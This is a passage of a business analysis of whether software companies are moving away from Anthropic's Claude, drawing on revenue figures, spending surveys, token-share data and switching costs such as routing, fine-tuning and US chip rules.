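Routing works less well for agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, and that new input cost nearly eight times as much as text the model had already stored. At Opus 5.5's list price, reading 86,200 new tokens costs about $0.34, compared with roughly $0.04 at an eighth of the price. A router that switches models mid-task loses the discount on stored text, so using one model for the whole task often makes more sense.

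A start-up can write its own router or buy the service from a company such as OpenRouter. Buying is quicker, but it adds another supplier that handles customers' data and can change its prices.

### Testing, tuning and training

A router needs good tests, because public benchmarks don't measure how well a model does one company's work. The company can collect a few hundred real requests, with its customers' permission, and run them through each model. Suppose Claude gets 190 of 200 right and a cheaper model gets 180. That gap could partly be chance, and its importance depends on the mistakes, since missed clauses would matter much more to a legal start-up than a few badly spaced buttons would to a design one. Staff also have to update the tests as customers' requests change.

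A company can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. This may let a small model match a much larger one on that job. But fine-tuning requires good examples, specialists and computing power, and the company may have to repeat the work when a better base model comes out. Anthropic's terms also prohibit using Claude's answers to train a rival model.

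Few companies do this kind of training. In a survey for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, the share of AI developers doing it rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and 91% of them relied on outside partners, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Cursor worked with Fireworks, a company that runs models for others. Fireworks supplied the computing infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

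Almost no software company can afford to train a leading model from scratch. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A start-up could train a small model for a narrow task, but even Cursor began with somebody else's model.

Running an open-weight model can be difficult too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they take 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most start-ups would rent the model from a hosting company. Fireworks offers it on servers in the United States with zero data retention, which helps customers who don't want to send data to China. Several hosts can sell the same model, so a customer can switch hosts more easily than it can replace Anthropic.

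Several software executives have argued that every company should prepare to switch AI suppliers. Ashish Nagar, chief executive of Level AI, said companies need systems in which "any model is a replaceable component". Arun Hiremath, chief business officer at EvoluteIQ, said companies can't build a long-term strategy around one supplier's commercial decisions.

The advice is sensible, but both men's companies benefit from it. EvoluteIQ sells a platform for automating business processes, which is more attractive to customers who want something between themselves and the model suppliers. Level AI sells AI software for customer-service teams and gains if buyers see the big labs as risky. Leehealey's company also sells AI software, but his interest matters less because he is complaining about something he says happened to it, a $30,000 daily bill.

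### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Claude Design came out early in the second quarter, when revenue grew by 144%. Growth fell to 47% in the third quarter, when the Journal published its article.

A loss of trust might have contributed to that slowdown, but several other explanations have better support. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back would raise growth only to about 52%, so the cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. Besides competition from OpenAI, Mowshowitz mentions the data-retention dispute, disappointment with several Opus models, and claims that businesses use less AI in summer. Of these, only the data-retention dispute is partly about trust.

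Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending roughly nine times as much. That figure mostly reflects the heaviest users. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they provided 74% of revenue. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

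Many small software companies could have left Anthropic without noticeably changing these totals. If 100 start-ups that each paid Anthropic $1 million a year left, its quarterly revenue would fall by $25 million, or about 0.15% of the third-quarter total. Anthropic also depends less on any one large customer than it used to. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* described a heavy dependence on Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 2025, but no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

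Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the day, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). By 28 November, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. The fall could have had many causes besides a loss of customers' trust.

### Where businesses spend their money

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending on AI, has the broadest comparison of suppliers. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed about 400 American decision-makers for it in September, five months after Claude Design came out. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives the change in open-weight models' share of spending.

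| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of API spending | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI's share of API spending | 27% | 31% |
| Google's share of API spending | 21% | 9% |
| Open-weight models' share of tokens | 11% | 19% |
| Open-weight models' share of model spending | 6% | 4% |

Use of open-weight models rose but spending on them fell because they became so cheap. Their average price was $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Of every 100 million tokens, the 19 million used on open-weight models cost about $2.50, and the 81 million used on closed models cost about $57. Open-weight models therefore receive only 4% of the money. Because work that costs $1 on a closed model costs less than 20 cents on an open-weight model, the spending figures understate how much work has moved.

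Menlo has invested in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, so it has an interest in good news about both. Its figures also compare one year with the next, so the table would show a large gain even if Anthropic's share had peaked in the spring and fallen by September.

OpenRouter's report shows a much larger move to open-weight models. It covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that customers sent through the service in the year to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. The report is better evidence than survey answers in one way, because it records actual use. But OpenRouter sells easy switching, so it attracts people who want to switch and gains when others do too.

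CodeSOTA's snapshot shows that cheap models were already gaining before Claude Design came out, so it may be a coincidence that Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter soon afterwards. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones for 27 consecutive weeks by 1 November. That run began in the week of 27 April, ten days after the launch.

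Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software, has data on what its customers buy. In March 2026 Anthropic received over 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from about half ten weeks earlier (Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026)). Claude Design arrived when Anthropic was unusually popular with new customers. Ramp (2026) later ranked Anthropic the fastest-growing software company on its platform, with adoption up 142% in a year.

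By autumn, growth in AI spending had slowed among Ramp's customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that spending rose only 1.65% from September to October, and that 1% of businesses provided 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp sells software for controlling spending, so it benefits when companies worry about AI bills. Its customers are also not a random sample, and it may not count Claude usage bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as spending on Anthropic.

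A smaller survey suggests that many companies use Claude without building everything around it. Marshall (2026) reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that only 17 of 45 businesses using Anthropic's agent platform in August called it their main one, compared with 52 of 75 for OpenAI's. The samples are small and don't show whether distrust was the reason, but companies that run Claude through someone else's platform can probably replace it more easily.

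### How soon would lost trust show?

Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. Kahn explains that, according to the company's prospectus, many contracts let customers reduce their use or stop with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to pay $13.8 billion in the future, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Anthropic has been offering customers discounts for signing longer contracts with minimum payments, so future departures may take longer to show.

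A company with a router and good tests could move much of its work within days, and if a large number had done so in May or August, it would probably have shown up by the end of September. Fine-tuning a replacement takes longer. New founders who choose another supplier today would have the slowest effect, because their bills are small and may not matter to Anthropic for years.

Customers also reconsider Claude often, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released within the past six months (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). If distrust were the main problem, a better model would not bring most of the lost customers back. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That counts against the idea that customers in general were leaving, but it doesn't show whether companies that compete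 with Anthropic were.

### What makes switching hard

Companies usually add suppliers instead of replacing one. In a 2025 Menlo survey reported by BigDATAwire, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Before Claude Design came out, 81% of the large businesses surveyed for the venture firm a16z's *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* were using or testing at least three families of models. The firm also found that switching was becoming more costly.

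The main reason to keep Claude is that open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. This may not matter for a simple edit, but on a long coding task, a cheaper model that fails halfway can cost more than it saves because an engineer has to find and fix the mistake.

American companies that choose open-weight models also depend heavily on Chinese labs. Menlo found that 89% of their spending on such models went to Chinese ones, including 61% to Kimi. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could slow those labs down. It requires data centres abroad to get a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes what Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, call a loophole that gave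 Chinese labs access to Nvidia chips.

The rule doesn't stop an American start-up from running a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but it could delay later versions and widen the gap with Claude. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

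Moving to another closed supplier has its own risks. After SpaceX, which develops competing AI models, bought Cursor's maker in August 2026, OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). It's unclear whether OpenAI did so. The reported reason was Cursor's ownership, much like Anthropic's reason for restricting Windsurf a year earlier.

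Founders may benefit from open-weight models even if they stay with Anthropic. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models can limit what the big labs charge without winning much of the market. Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, though it's unclear how much of the cut was due to cheaper competitors.
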